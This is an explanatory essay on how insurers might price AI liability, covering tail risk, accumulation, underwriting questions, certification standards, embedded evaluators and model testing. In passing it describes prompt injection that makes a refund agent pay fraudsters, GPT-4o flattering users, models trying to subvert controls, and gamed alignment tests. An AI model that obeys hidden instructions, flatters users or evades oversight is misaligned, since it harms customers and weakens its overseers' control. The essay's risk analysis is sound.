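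Separate classes would not help if losses within a class have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous losses account for most of the total. The average loss is finite if doubling the size of a loss always cuts the chance of exceeding it by more than half, but infinite if the chance always falls by less than half. When it is infinite, the average of the observed losses keeps climbing as more claims arrive.

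When the average loss is infinite, selling more policies makes the insurer less safe. Suppose that each time the size of a loss doubles, the chance of a loss at least that large falls only to 57% of what it was. If the insurer writes ten times as many independent policies, it collects ten times the premiums, but its loss in a year of given rarity, such as the worst in 200, grows about 18-fold. Insuring 10,000 bakeries instead of ten made the insurer safe, but with losses like these, 10,000 policies would be more dangerous than ten.

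Nobody has shown that AI losses follow such a pattern. Trout and colleagues say only that they could come to follow it if developers make little effort to control the worst outcomes. A policy limit also caps the insurer's losses, which makes their average finite. The developer still bears any losses above the limit, so a frontier developer can buy a well-priced policy and remain mostly uninsured.

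### One cause, many claims

Modest losses can be just as dangerous if many happen at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. Most AI deployments depend on the same three model providers, so a single defect could affect a large share of any insurer's policies.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 downstream developers for up to $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount through its own mistake. The insurer should expect ten such losses a year, which total $50 million, or $50,000 per policy. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a defect in one provider's model causes a full loss at the 300 developers who build on it. This raises average claims by $30 million a year, but when the defect appears it costs the insurer $1.5 billion.

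An insurer that needs enough capital to survive the worst year in 200 must be able to cover a $1.5 billion loss that it should expect once every 50 years. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the insurer must pay them $150 million a year, which is more than all the expected claims. This raises the break-even premium from a little over $50,000 to about $230,000. Insuring another 1,000 developers with the same mix of suppliers doesn't lower the premium, because the bad year then costs $3 billion. The insurer could lose even more if it also covers the provider, because the same defect would bring claims from both the provider and the developers.

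Shared failures have already occurred on a small scale. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Trout and colleagues also describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Attacks that would work on nearly all AI agents have been demonstrated, but none has yet caused a major loss.

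A simultaneous loss is less likely than the providers' market shares suggest. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready. Companies also replace or patch so much of their software every few months that a hidden flaw has less time to build up claims than asbestos had. A second provider helps during an outage but is much less useful against wrong advice, because the agents may have acted on the advice for weeks before anyone thinks of switching.

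### When the harm is clear and the law isn't

An insurer may know exactly what a failure cost the victim and still not know what the developer will owe. Wolf River Electric can count the contracts it lost, but whether Google must pay for them depends on how courts apply defamation law to search results that no person wrote. Insurers face similar uncertainty about how blame will be divided among the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the customer who used it.

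An insurer cannot rely on averaging over the possible rulings, because courts follow precedent. Suppose AI agents cause 100 losses of $10 million each, and there is a 20% chance that a developer must pay for any one of them. If every court decided independently, the insurer should expect about 20 awards, or $200 million, with a standard deviation of four awards. But if one appeal decides the question for all 100 cases, the insurer has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $200 million, but selling more policies will not make the result predictable.

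Past claims are of limited help here because they reflect the law at the time. Liability insurance in the United States nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly, according to Trout and colleagues, because legal doctrine changed in ways insurers had not foreseen. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights* (2025), write that legal ambiguity and the danger of extreme losses make insurers hesitate to offer high limits for generative AI. Legislation could reduce the uncertainty faster than claims could, for example by giving developers a defence if they meet a recognised safety standard. That would help only if the standard is good, since a poor one would protect careless developers too.

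### Where tables could still work

The case against rate tables is much weaker for ordinary losses at downstream developers, because many of these harms also occur without AI. If an AI agent leaks 50,000 medical records, notifying the patients costs about what it would if an employee had leaked them. Defamation, bad professional advice and copyright infringement also have decades of claims history, which Trout and colleagues expect to provide usable baselines. An insurer can use claims data from these lines to estimate the cost per victim, then focus on estimating how often AI causes the harm and how many people each failure harms. The number of victims is harder to estimate, because an agent can repeat one mistake with every customer.

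Existing policies already follow this logic to some extent. CSIS notes that general and product liability policies still generally cover injuries and property damage from AI defects, and that cyber policies do the same for privacy breaches. But it overstates the gap in cover when it treats a Geneva Association grid of 14 AI risks and eight lines of insurance as a map of missing cover. Many of the 90 exclusions it counts in the grid pair a risk with a line that nobody would expect to cover it, such as patent infringement with employment insurance.

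Downstream developers are also easier to rate because there are many of them. Suppose there are 5,000 and 4% have a claim each year. One year's data would include 200 claims, enough for a weight of 0.43 even under the strict square-root rule, and would still be current. But a coding agent and a medical chatbot don't belong in the same class. If the insurer divides the 5,000 developers into ten equal classes, each has 20 claims a year and a weight of only 0.14. An insurer with a tenth of the market would see only two claims per class each year.

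Insurers are most likely to use rate tables first for about the first million dollars of a downstream developer's cover, where losses are frequent and past claims are a fair guide to their size. Above that, the models developers share and the unsettled law matter more than a developer's trade or turnover, and adding another row to the table would not capture them.

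## What does an underwriter examine in an AI developer?

Without a table of prices, the underwriter has to work out how a particular company might cause a loss and how soon the company would notice. Suppose a 60-person company with $20 million in revenue sells retailers an AI agent that answers their customers' emails and issues refunds. The agent runs on a model from a large provider. The company wants $5 million of errors and omissions cover with a retention of $250,000.

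### From application to decision

The broker first sends several insurers a submission describing the product and the cover the company wants, along with financial statements, past claims and sample contracts. Some insurers refuse at once because they don't cover AI products, or because they already insure too many companies that depend on the same model provider.

An interested underwriter replies with a questionnaire. No standard version exists yet, and Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write one. Panos Leledakis, founder of the IFA Academy, told IAPP that insurers' attention to AI governance seemed "directional rather than formalized".

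The underwriter next checks the answers against documents, such as test results from before the last release, the log of incidents since then, and a list of the agent's permissions. These can contradict the questionnaire. The refund company might answer that a person reviews large refunds, while the permissions show that the agent can pay out up to $5,000 by itself. The underwriter then interviews staff, ideally including the engineer on call at weekends as well as the chief executive. For a large policy, the insurer may also want an outside firm to audit the controls or test the agent.

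Underwriters can commit the insurer only up to a certain limit and for certain kinds of business, so they often refer unfamiliar technologies to a senior colleague. The insurer then refuses cover or offers it, sometimes with conditions. Here it might agree to start cover once the company requires human approval for refunds above $100 and sets up a daily check for unusual totals. The company can accept or negotiate. It can also ask the broker to find a less demanding insurer, which limits how much evidence any underwriter can insist on.

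Trout and colleagues concede that such a thorough assessment takes too much effort for many customers. Cyber insurers had the same problem and now rely heavily on automated scans, which take minutes and check an applicant's systems from the outside. A scan can find an unpatched server, but it can't show that an agent has permission to issue refunds. To automate that check, an insurer would need data from the developer, its cloud company or its model provider.

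### How the answers bear on losses

The product and its customers determine who can sue and for how much. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both might use the same model and safeguards, but a trading error can cost clients money within seconds, while a lawyer may correct a bad summary before anyone relies on it.

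Their questions about autonomy begin with whether the system recommends actions or carries them out. They also cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: to process input from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up accounts and sends money. A fraudster could therefore hide instructions in an email and have the agent carry them out. A $100 ceiling wouldn't satisfy the rule, but it would limit how much the fraudster could steal with each email.

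Human oversight is useful only if reviewers have time to disagree. If one employee approves 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, each action gets about 14 seconds. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often reviewers override the agent. A rate near zero could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers approve its actions without reading them.

They think some of the most useful information is about what the people in charge of AI risk know, what powers they have, and how they have performed before. The underwriter can check whether these people can explain the main safeguards on their company's own agents, and whether they can stop a release without permission from the head of sales. The underwriter should also ask when they last stopped one, because if the company has never delayed a release, they may not be able to use that power in practice.

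A frontier developer will also have a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The framework reduces losses only if the company follows it, and a plaintiff can use an ignored framework to argue that the company knew what care was needed.

Security matters most for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely. The developer can end most other failures by turning the system off, but it has no way to recall a stolen copy.

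Logs help the developer notice an error early, which can limit the loss. They also help establish whether the fault lay in the provider's model or in the developer's own settings, which Trout and colleagues warn is often impossible without proper logs. This distinction affects who pays if the policy excludes failures of the provider's model. An incident response plan should name someone who can disable the agent at any hour, and the underwriter can ask when the company last rehearsed the plan.

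Near-miss reports show which failures the company caught before they caused a loss. If a company's agents perform millions of tasks, an empty log suggests that near misses are going unnoticed or unreported. But if an underwriter raises the premium for every near miss, companies will soon stop reporting them, so it makes more sense to ask what the company changed after each one.

Ordinary contracts and accounts can matter as much as anything technical. Many technology companies promise customers an indemnity, a commitment to pay for certain losses or legal claims. If the refund company has 200 customers and has promised each up to $1 million, it could owe as much as $200 million, 40 times the policy limit it wants. The underwriter also needs to know whether the company could pay the $250,000 retention and has enough cash to keep its safety staff through the policy year.

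### Questions for frontier and downstream developers

Trout and colleagues wrote their list of questions mainly for companies that build or use agents. Many of the questions have no useful answer when the applicant trained the underlying model, because the applicant's customers use it for almost everything.

| Subject | Downstream developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users and purpose | Usually a specific product and type of customer | Almost any; ask which customers and uses it refuses |
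| Power to act | Depends on permissions the developer sets | Customers set most permissions; ask about the developer's own internal agents |
| Handoff to a person | A central question for each product | Mainly the customer's job |
| Training data | Matters if the developer trains the model further | Central, because of copyright claims |
| Model weights | Usually the provider's job to protect | Central |
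| Release decisions, logs, incidents and near misses | Needed for each product | Needed for internal models as well as released ones |

Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, suggests in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that insurers of frontier developers look at the computing power used in training, evaluations of capability and safety, and how widely the developer deploys the model. Under this proposal, insurers would reassess the developer after a major new training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Smaller updates could continue under the existing policy. This would spare the insurer a new assessment every few weeks, although someone must still decide whether an update is small.

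### Two developers with the same model

A rival of the refund company uses the same model, has the same revenue and scores equally well on tests. At the class rate used earlier, $4 per $1,000 of revenue, each company would pay $80,000.

Suppose each agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day, and an update makes both agents wrongly approve 2% of them, at an average of $80. Each agent then approves 100 bad refunds a day, worth $8,000. The rival checks the daily totals and stops the error after two days, when $16,000 has been lost. The applicant has no such check and finds the error after 72 days, the same time Anthropic took to find the false police tip. By then $576,000 has been lost. If the retailers recover all their losses, the rival's $16,000 falls within its retention, so it pays the full amount itself, while the applicant's insurer pays $326,000.

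The agent's permissions also affect the possible loss. If a fraudster sends 200 emails with hidden instructions and every one succeeds, the applicant's agent can pay out $1 million, at $5,000 per email. The rival's agent would lose at most $20,000 in the same attack if it can pay no more than $100 without approval. A class rate based on revenue, industry or even the model's capability would not reflect these differences.

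The same is true of frontier developers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in OpenAI's development process. Weil attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own staff inside AI companies, but an underwriter who examined only released models would have missed the danger.

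### Culture and character

Some differences between AI developers never appear in a document. Underwriters of directors and officers insurance have long faced this problem, because the losses they insure depend on how executives behave. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed 41 people in that market between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters from 14 insurers. The others were brokers, actuaries, lawyers, corporate risk managers and claims specialists.

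The insurers said they tried to price each company individually and looked closely at how it was run. They cared most about what Baker and Griffith call "deep governance", such as a firm's culture and its managers' character, rather than the formal structures that academics usually studied. At an AI developer, a safety committee would be part of the formal structure, while culture would include whether engineers bring the committee bad news and whether executives have ever given up a launch on its advice.

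The study is good evidence that experienced underwriters believe they can learn something from such judgements, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Baker and Griffith found their interviewees through referrals, starting with leaders of a professional society, and acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They could not use market data to check whether badly run firms paid more, because premiums and limits were not public. They argue that insurers' behaviour still counts as evidence because insurers have the most money at stake. That is reasonable, but people often lose money on judgements they were confident about.

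Later work is less encouraging. According to *Failed Governance* (2018), a commentary on a book by the same two researchers, they found that these insurers do not vary premiums with risk. Underwriters may have tried to price governance and failed, perhaps because competitors undercut them. Verstein (2022) argues in *Changing Guards* that insurers instead ignore even terrible governance because they expect to recover their losses from the same client in later years. An AI insurer could do the same if it expects a long relationship with a fast-growing developer.

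An insurer that judges a company's culture may not try to improve it. Insurance Journal (2007) describes a companion study in which Baker and Griffith found that directors and officers (D&O) insurers neither required nor provided measures to prevent losses. But Miazad (2024), in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, finds that some have begun to monitor how clients manage climate risk, and argues that they have more reason to do so because climate change threatens the insurance industry itself. A defect shared by thousands of AI products might give insurers a similar reason to monitor AI developers.

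AI underwriters will find it hard to learn from experience whether their judgement is any good. Suppose an insurer correctly rates 20 developers as well run and 20 as badly run, and the well-run developers average 0.1 claims a year each while the badly run ones average 0.3. The insurer should expect two claims a year from the well-run group and six from the badly run group, but there is about a 10% chance that the well-run group will have at least as many claims as the other in the first year. If the ratings are worthless and every developer averages 0.2 claims a year, there is also about a 10% chance that the group rated badly run will have at least four more claims than the other. One year's results therefore can't settle whether the ratings are good, and with six frontier developers, even ten years of results might not be enough.

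The insurer can check sooner whether two underwriters reach the same view after interviewing the same company independently. Persistent disagreement would show that a developer's price depends on which underwriter it met, though agreement wouldn't prove the underwriters right.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate from an outside auditor gives the underwriter firmer evidence than an impression of the developer. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks for AI, including ISO 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, and AIUC-1 from AIUC.

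| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Revisions | Probably every five years | Every several years | Quarterly |
| Technical depth | High-level principles | Principles with suggested controls | Detailed controls |
| Reliability tests | Required, with no set score | Recommended, with no set score | Required quarterly, with minimum scores |
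| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |

The standards differ most clearly on hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers against source material, and a company must pass an outside evaluation to be certified. NIST names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. ISO 42001 doesn't mention it, and its closest requirement is that an organisation define and document how it checks its systems.

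An ISO certificate would therefore show the underwriter that the refund company has a process for testing its agent, but not that the agent performed well. An AIUC-1 certificate would give more evidence about the agent itself, but it would go out of date sooner, because the company might change the agent's permissions the day after the test.

AIUC has an interest in this comparison. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work there. They disclose the conflict and say they used the same criteria for every standard, relied on the published texts, and included AIUC-1's disadvantages. They describe it as more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standard, and say it changes fairly often. Their co-authors checked the section for accuracy but take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

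The facts in the table are easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether frequent revision and minimum scores are the right things to value, since AIUC designed its standard around them. Trout and colleagues do not show that certified companies have fewer or smaller losses, which is what an insurer most needs to know. A narrow test with a pass mark could even mislead if developers tune their agents to pass it.

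How far a certification can be trusted also depends partly on who pays the certifier. Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, much as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil prefers verifiers that answer to an insurer, which loses money if the assessment is wrong. By that reasoning, AIUC-1 certification deserves more trust if AIUC or its insurers pay the claims of certified companies than if AIUC earns most of its money from certification.

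AIUC-1 is also of little use for a frontier developer, because it covers companies' use of agents and has no controls for the providers of the underlying models. Even for downstream developers, Trout and colleagues treat certification as a minimum that the underwriter should add to, because a certified trading agent remains more dangerous than a certified summariser.

### Wrong answers and secrets

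Underwriters may not realise how much less they know than the developers they insure. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is large, although the surveys covered different groups and asked different questions.

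Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, either because they misunderstand a question or because they lie. Return to the earlier example in which half of all developers are careful and lose $50,000 a year on average, while the careless half lose $150,000. The insurer asks whether they monitor their agents. All the careful ones truthfully say yes, but so do three-quarters of the careless ones, who don't. Among those who say yes, about 57% are careful, so their average loss is:

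0.57 × $50,000 + 0.43 × $150,000 ≈ $93,000

The question lowers the expected loss only from $100,000 to $93,000. Suppose an audit then exposes four out of five false answers. About 87% of the developers who pass are careful, and the average loss among all who pass falls to about $63,000. A careful developer would gain from the audit if it cost less than the $30,000 a year it could save in premiums. A careless developer would rather avoid the audit, so willingness to undergo one is evidence that a developer is careful.

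The amount of cover an applicant wants may also be a sign of risk. Gillan and Panasian (2015), in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, found that Canadian companies with this insurance were more likely to face lawsuits, and that the likelihood rose with the amount of cover. Moral hazard could explain this, but it could also be that companies buy more insurance when they expect trouble, or that plaintiffs prefer insured defendants. An underwriter should at least ask why a developer suddenly wants to double its limit.

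Developers have good reasons to keep some of the missing information secret, since details of security or training methods would help thieves and competitors. But secrecy can also hide facts that affect the insurer's view of a company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible.

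METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An underwriter with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

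More access wouldn't remove the gap entirely, because developers are uncertain about their own models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. Weil proposes that insurers charge more where evidence is thin, to give developers a financial reason to make their systems easier to assess.

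### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

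An assessment that METR began before this arrangement shows how much redaction can matter. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

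A House of Commons committee later asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors.

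Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to examine a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

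Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilots fall short of that promise.

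Even METR's fuller access at Anthropic has critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR discloses the social ties. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet govern what such evaluators may see or how they report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

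An insurer could reasonably use these reports to learn how a developer is run. They may show whether the developer's public statements match its private ones, whether its monitoring works, and which requests for access it refused (Transluce plans to publish these). They are much less useful for estimating insured losses, because the evaluators study deception, loss of control and the pace of research, while most claims so far have concerned copyright, injuries and customers' financial losses. An insurer that relied on the reports without seeing the redacted evidence would also be trusting organisations that pay nothing if they are wrong.

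A better arrangement would let the insurer ask the evaluators specific questions in confidence, such as how long the developer took to detect its last ten incidents. The evaluators could answer without revealing how the models work. Transluce's terms do not provide for this, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

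## Can tests of a model stand in for missing claims?

Unlike a fire insurer, an AI insurer can run large numbers of trials to see how often failures occur. Testers can send a copy of the refund agent thousands of invented emails in an afternoon and count the wrong refunds, without any retailer losing money. Whether these counts can replace the missing claims depends on how closely the test failures match the losses later claimed from the insurer.

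### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to many models to compare their scores. An insurer could use one to check whether the model behind the refund agent follows instructions as well as its competitors do, or whether a new version is worse than the old one. The insurer would learn little about how the agent handles refunds, because the tasks don't cover any retailer's rules. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular product.

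A performance evaluation measures how often a particular system fails under the conditions in which it will be used. Testers might write 3,000 emails like those shoppers send, connect the refund agent to a copy of the order database, and count how often it pays the wrong amount. This gives the insurer a failure rate for that agent with those instructions and permissions.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Testers might hide instructions in an email or keep arguing with the agent, since an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message. The insurer can use the results to estimate how bad a failure could be, for example by finding the largest refund a fraudster could obtain.

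Test results are a poor guide to how often a model's failures will happen in use. *Insuring Generative AI*, a 2024 white paper from the German reinsurer Munich Re (a reinsurer insures other insurers), suggests simulating many attacks on private data and using the success rate to estimate the frequency of losses. But that frequency also depends on how many attacks criminals attempt. If 2% of attacks succeed, the insurer should expect two successes a year from 100 attempts and 2,000 from 100,000.

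Chaos testing means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the practice. If one agent reads receipts and another issues refunds, testers could change a $90 receipt to $9,000 and see whether anything stops the payment. The test shows how far a fault spreads inside one company, but not whether it would also affect the insurer's other policyholders.

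### The missing link between failures and claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use scores from performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" until they have enough claims to build actuarial tables. An evaluation gives insurers a list of failures in simulated work, with their frequencies, in place of a record of past losses.

Tests are available now, and Trout and colleagues see two further advantages over industry-wide claims. A test applies to one system, whereas a table of claims averages over agents that may share a model but have very different safeguards. Tests also measure the current version of a system, while past claims may come from versions the developer has since withdrawn. AIUC certifies agents partly through tests like these, so it would gain if insurers accepted the argument.

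Suppose the refund agent handles 10 million emails a year and makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests. As with the frontier developers that had no catastrophes, the 95% upper bound on its mistake rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or one mistake in 1,000 emails. At that rate, it would make 10,000 mistakes a year.

The insurer also needs to know what share of mistakes lead to claims. If 1 in 10,000 does, and each claim costs the insurer $200,000 after the retention, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. If 1 in 1,000 does, the expected loss is $2 million. More tests would not show which rate is right. After 30,000 clean tests, the insurer could lower both loss estimates tenfold, but the second would still be ten times the first.

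Nobody has measured what share of an AI agent's mistakes lead to claims, and the share is hard to guess because it depends on several fractions. Suppose one mistake in ten does real harm, the retailer notices one in ten of those and traces it to the agent, and one in ten of those leads to a claim above the retention. Then one mistake in 1,000 leads to such a claim. If each fraction is half as large, only one in 8,000 does.

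The link also differs between companies. The refund company and its rival made mistakes at the same rate, but only the one that was slow to notice them cost its insurer money.

The tests must also resemble the real work. Suppose 1% of real emails are of a kind the testers left out, such as complaints in Portuguese, and the agent mishandles one in ten of them. That adds 10,000 mistakes a year to the 10,000 that the clean record could not rule out.

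Xu and colleagues have tried to model the link between test results and claims. They point out that a pass or fail on a task doesn't show the value of what the agent could damage, or whether anyone could claim for it. Their method scores each action in an agent's log on features such as whether it is reversible and how much it affects. It combines these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the chance and cost of a claim. It treats actions that only read data as harmless, which seems too generous for an agent that can open confidential files.

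On simulated customers, this method had an average pricing error of $569 per task, compared with about $17,700 for charging every user of the same product the same price. But the researchers generated the simulated losses from their own rules, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover those rules. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the scores ranked a dangerous run above a safer one about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The scores are of some use to an underwriter, but they aren't evidence about claims.

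### Guarantees that pay for the failure itself

Under a performance guarantee, the insurer pays when the measured failure rate is too high, so it does not need to know how test results relate to claims. Munich Re, which sells these policies under the name aiSure, wrote its first in 2018 for a fraud detection model. A developer might promise customers that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If it catches fewer, Munich Re covers the resulting losses. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a payout requires no legal liability. A business can also insure AI that it built for itself, such as a carmaker's system for final inspections.

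*Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, describes the insured risk as errors above the expected number. Suppose the invoice-reading agent, with its guaranteed error rate below 2%, reads 100,000 invoices a year. Its true error rate is 1.5%, and the insurer pays $50 for every error beyond 2,000. The agent should make about 1,500 errors, with a standard deviation of 38. Exceeding 2,000 by bad luck alone would take a deviation of 13 times that amount, which will practically never happen. But if the error rate rises to 3%, the agent will make about 3,000 errors, and the insurer will owe about $50,000 for the 1,000 errors above the threshold.

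The premium for such a guarantee therefore mostly covers the risk that the original estimate was wrong or that conditions change. Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when the customer starts buying from suppliers whose invoices look different. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example when a new tax rule alters which invoices qualify for a deduction.

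Munich Re first reviews how the developer built, monitors and updates the model, then estimates future failures from past performance. It checks whether errors vary over time or between groups of cases. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to estimate future failures. Several of the researchers work at Munich Re.

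One of their examples is a model that predicts the health of a battery. Munich Re has insured a product of this kind: Carrier Management (2022) describes its guarantee for TWAICE, a company that estimates the condition of electric car batteries without manual testing. Suppose TWAICE promised to be within three percentage points of the true value. An insurer could set aside 1,000 batteries that the model had not seen in training, compare its predictions with measurements, and find 20 errors larger than three points. In this simple case, the method gives a failure rate of

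(20 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 2.1%

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next battery will be worse than any so far. Singh and colleagues prove that the average of such an estimate over possible samples is never below the true failure rate, whatever the pattern of the errors.

They also adjust for covariate shift by giving more weight to test cases that will be common in use. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 batteries came from cold climates and accounted for ten of the 20 errors. If 40% of the cars the developer will serve are in cold climates, the expected failure rate rises from about 2% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1.1%, or 4.7%. This adjustment assumes that the tests included every kind of battery that will be in use and that the same readings will continue to mean the same thing, so it doesn't protect against concept drift. Munich Re researchers have also studied models that sort cases into categories,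 for example in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024).

These guarantees are much narrower than liability insurance. An invoice agent might keep its error rate below 2% all year and still make one mistake that costs a customer $3 million, and the guarantee would pay nothing. For copyright and privacy claims, Munich Re's white paper says the company aims to move from performance-based cover to full liability cover as the law becomes clearer. Clearer law would help the company estimate the liability that a model's errors create.

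### Why a narrow task is easier to guarantee

Munich Re told Computer Weekly that its pricing approach "works for any black box model". That may be true of the model's internal design, but the white paper calls for each evaluation to cover a single specified task, with clear limits on the topics and format of user input. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, an insurer that sells guarantees with Munich Re, similarly told The Royal Gazette that each threshold depends on the particular model and promise.

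A battery suits this approach because someone can eventually measure its health and check the prediction. But there is no single correct way to summarise a contract, so the insurer and developer must first agree on what counts as a failure. Munich Re suggests counting clear cases, such as false information or harmful content, and ignoring small differences in quality. The tests must cover the full range of inputs or a representative sample of them.

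Testing each use this way quickly becomes impractical for a general-purpose model. If customers use it for 1,000 different purposes, 3,000 tests for each would mean three million tests. The insurer would also have to know how customers divide their work among those purposes, which may change in a month. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their pricing method, and would insure an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions. Downstream developers can often define such a role, but frontier developers usually can't. The largest bill for a frontier developer so far was for pirated books and had nothing to do with a model's error rate.

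### Do benchmarks predict losses?

Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current ways of evaluating models are not fit for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives the broker's reasons. A model with high scores can still make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The best scores also bunch near the maximum, which makes it hard for an underwriter to use them to tell good applicants from bad ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

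Trout and colleagues would mostly agree, which is why they want prices to depend on performance evaluations. But some of Gallagher Re's complaints apply to these evaluations too. Users can give a deployed system an effectively unlimited variety of inputs, and a test of one system doesn't show whether many policyholders' systems will fail together. An insurer could partly address the second problem by collecting the cases that each policyholder's agent gets wrong and testing all the other agents on them. If most of the agents fail on the same cases, the insurer has an accumulation problem, even if every agent has a low failure rate.

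Cost is a smaller obstacle. Gallagher Re reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, or about 6% of the $80,000 that the refund company would pay at the class rate. Getting access to a model may be harder. Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only to selected partners, and Gallagher Re warns that insurers will charge more or cover less if independent evaluators can't test such models.

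### Right once or right every time

A model's score can depend on how testers count correct answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers passed a model on a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all, the same models passed 86% of the groups on average.

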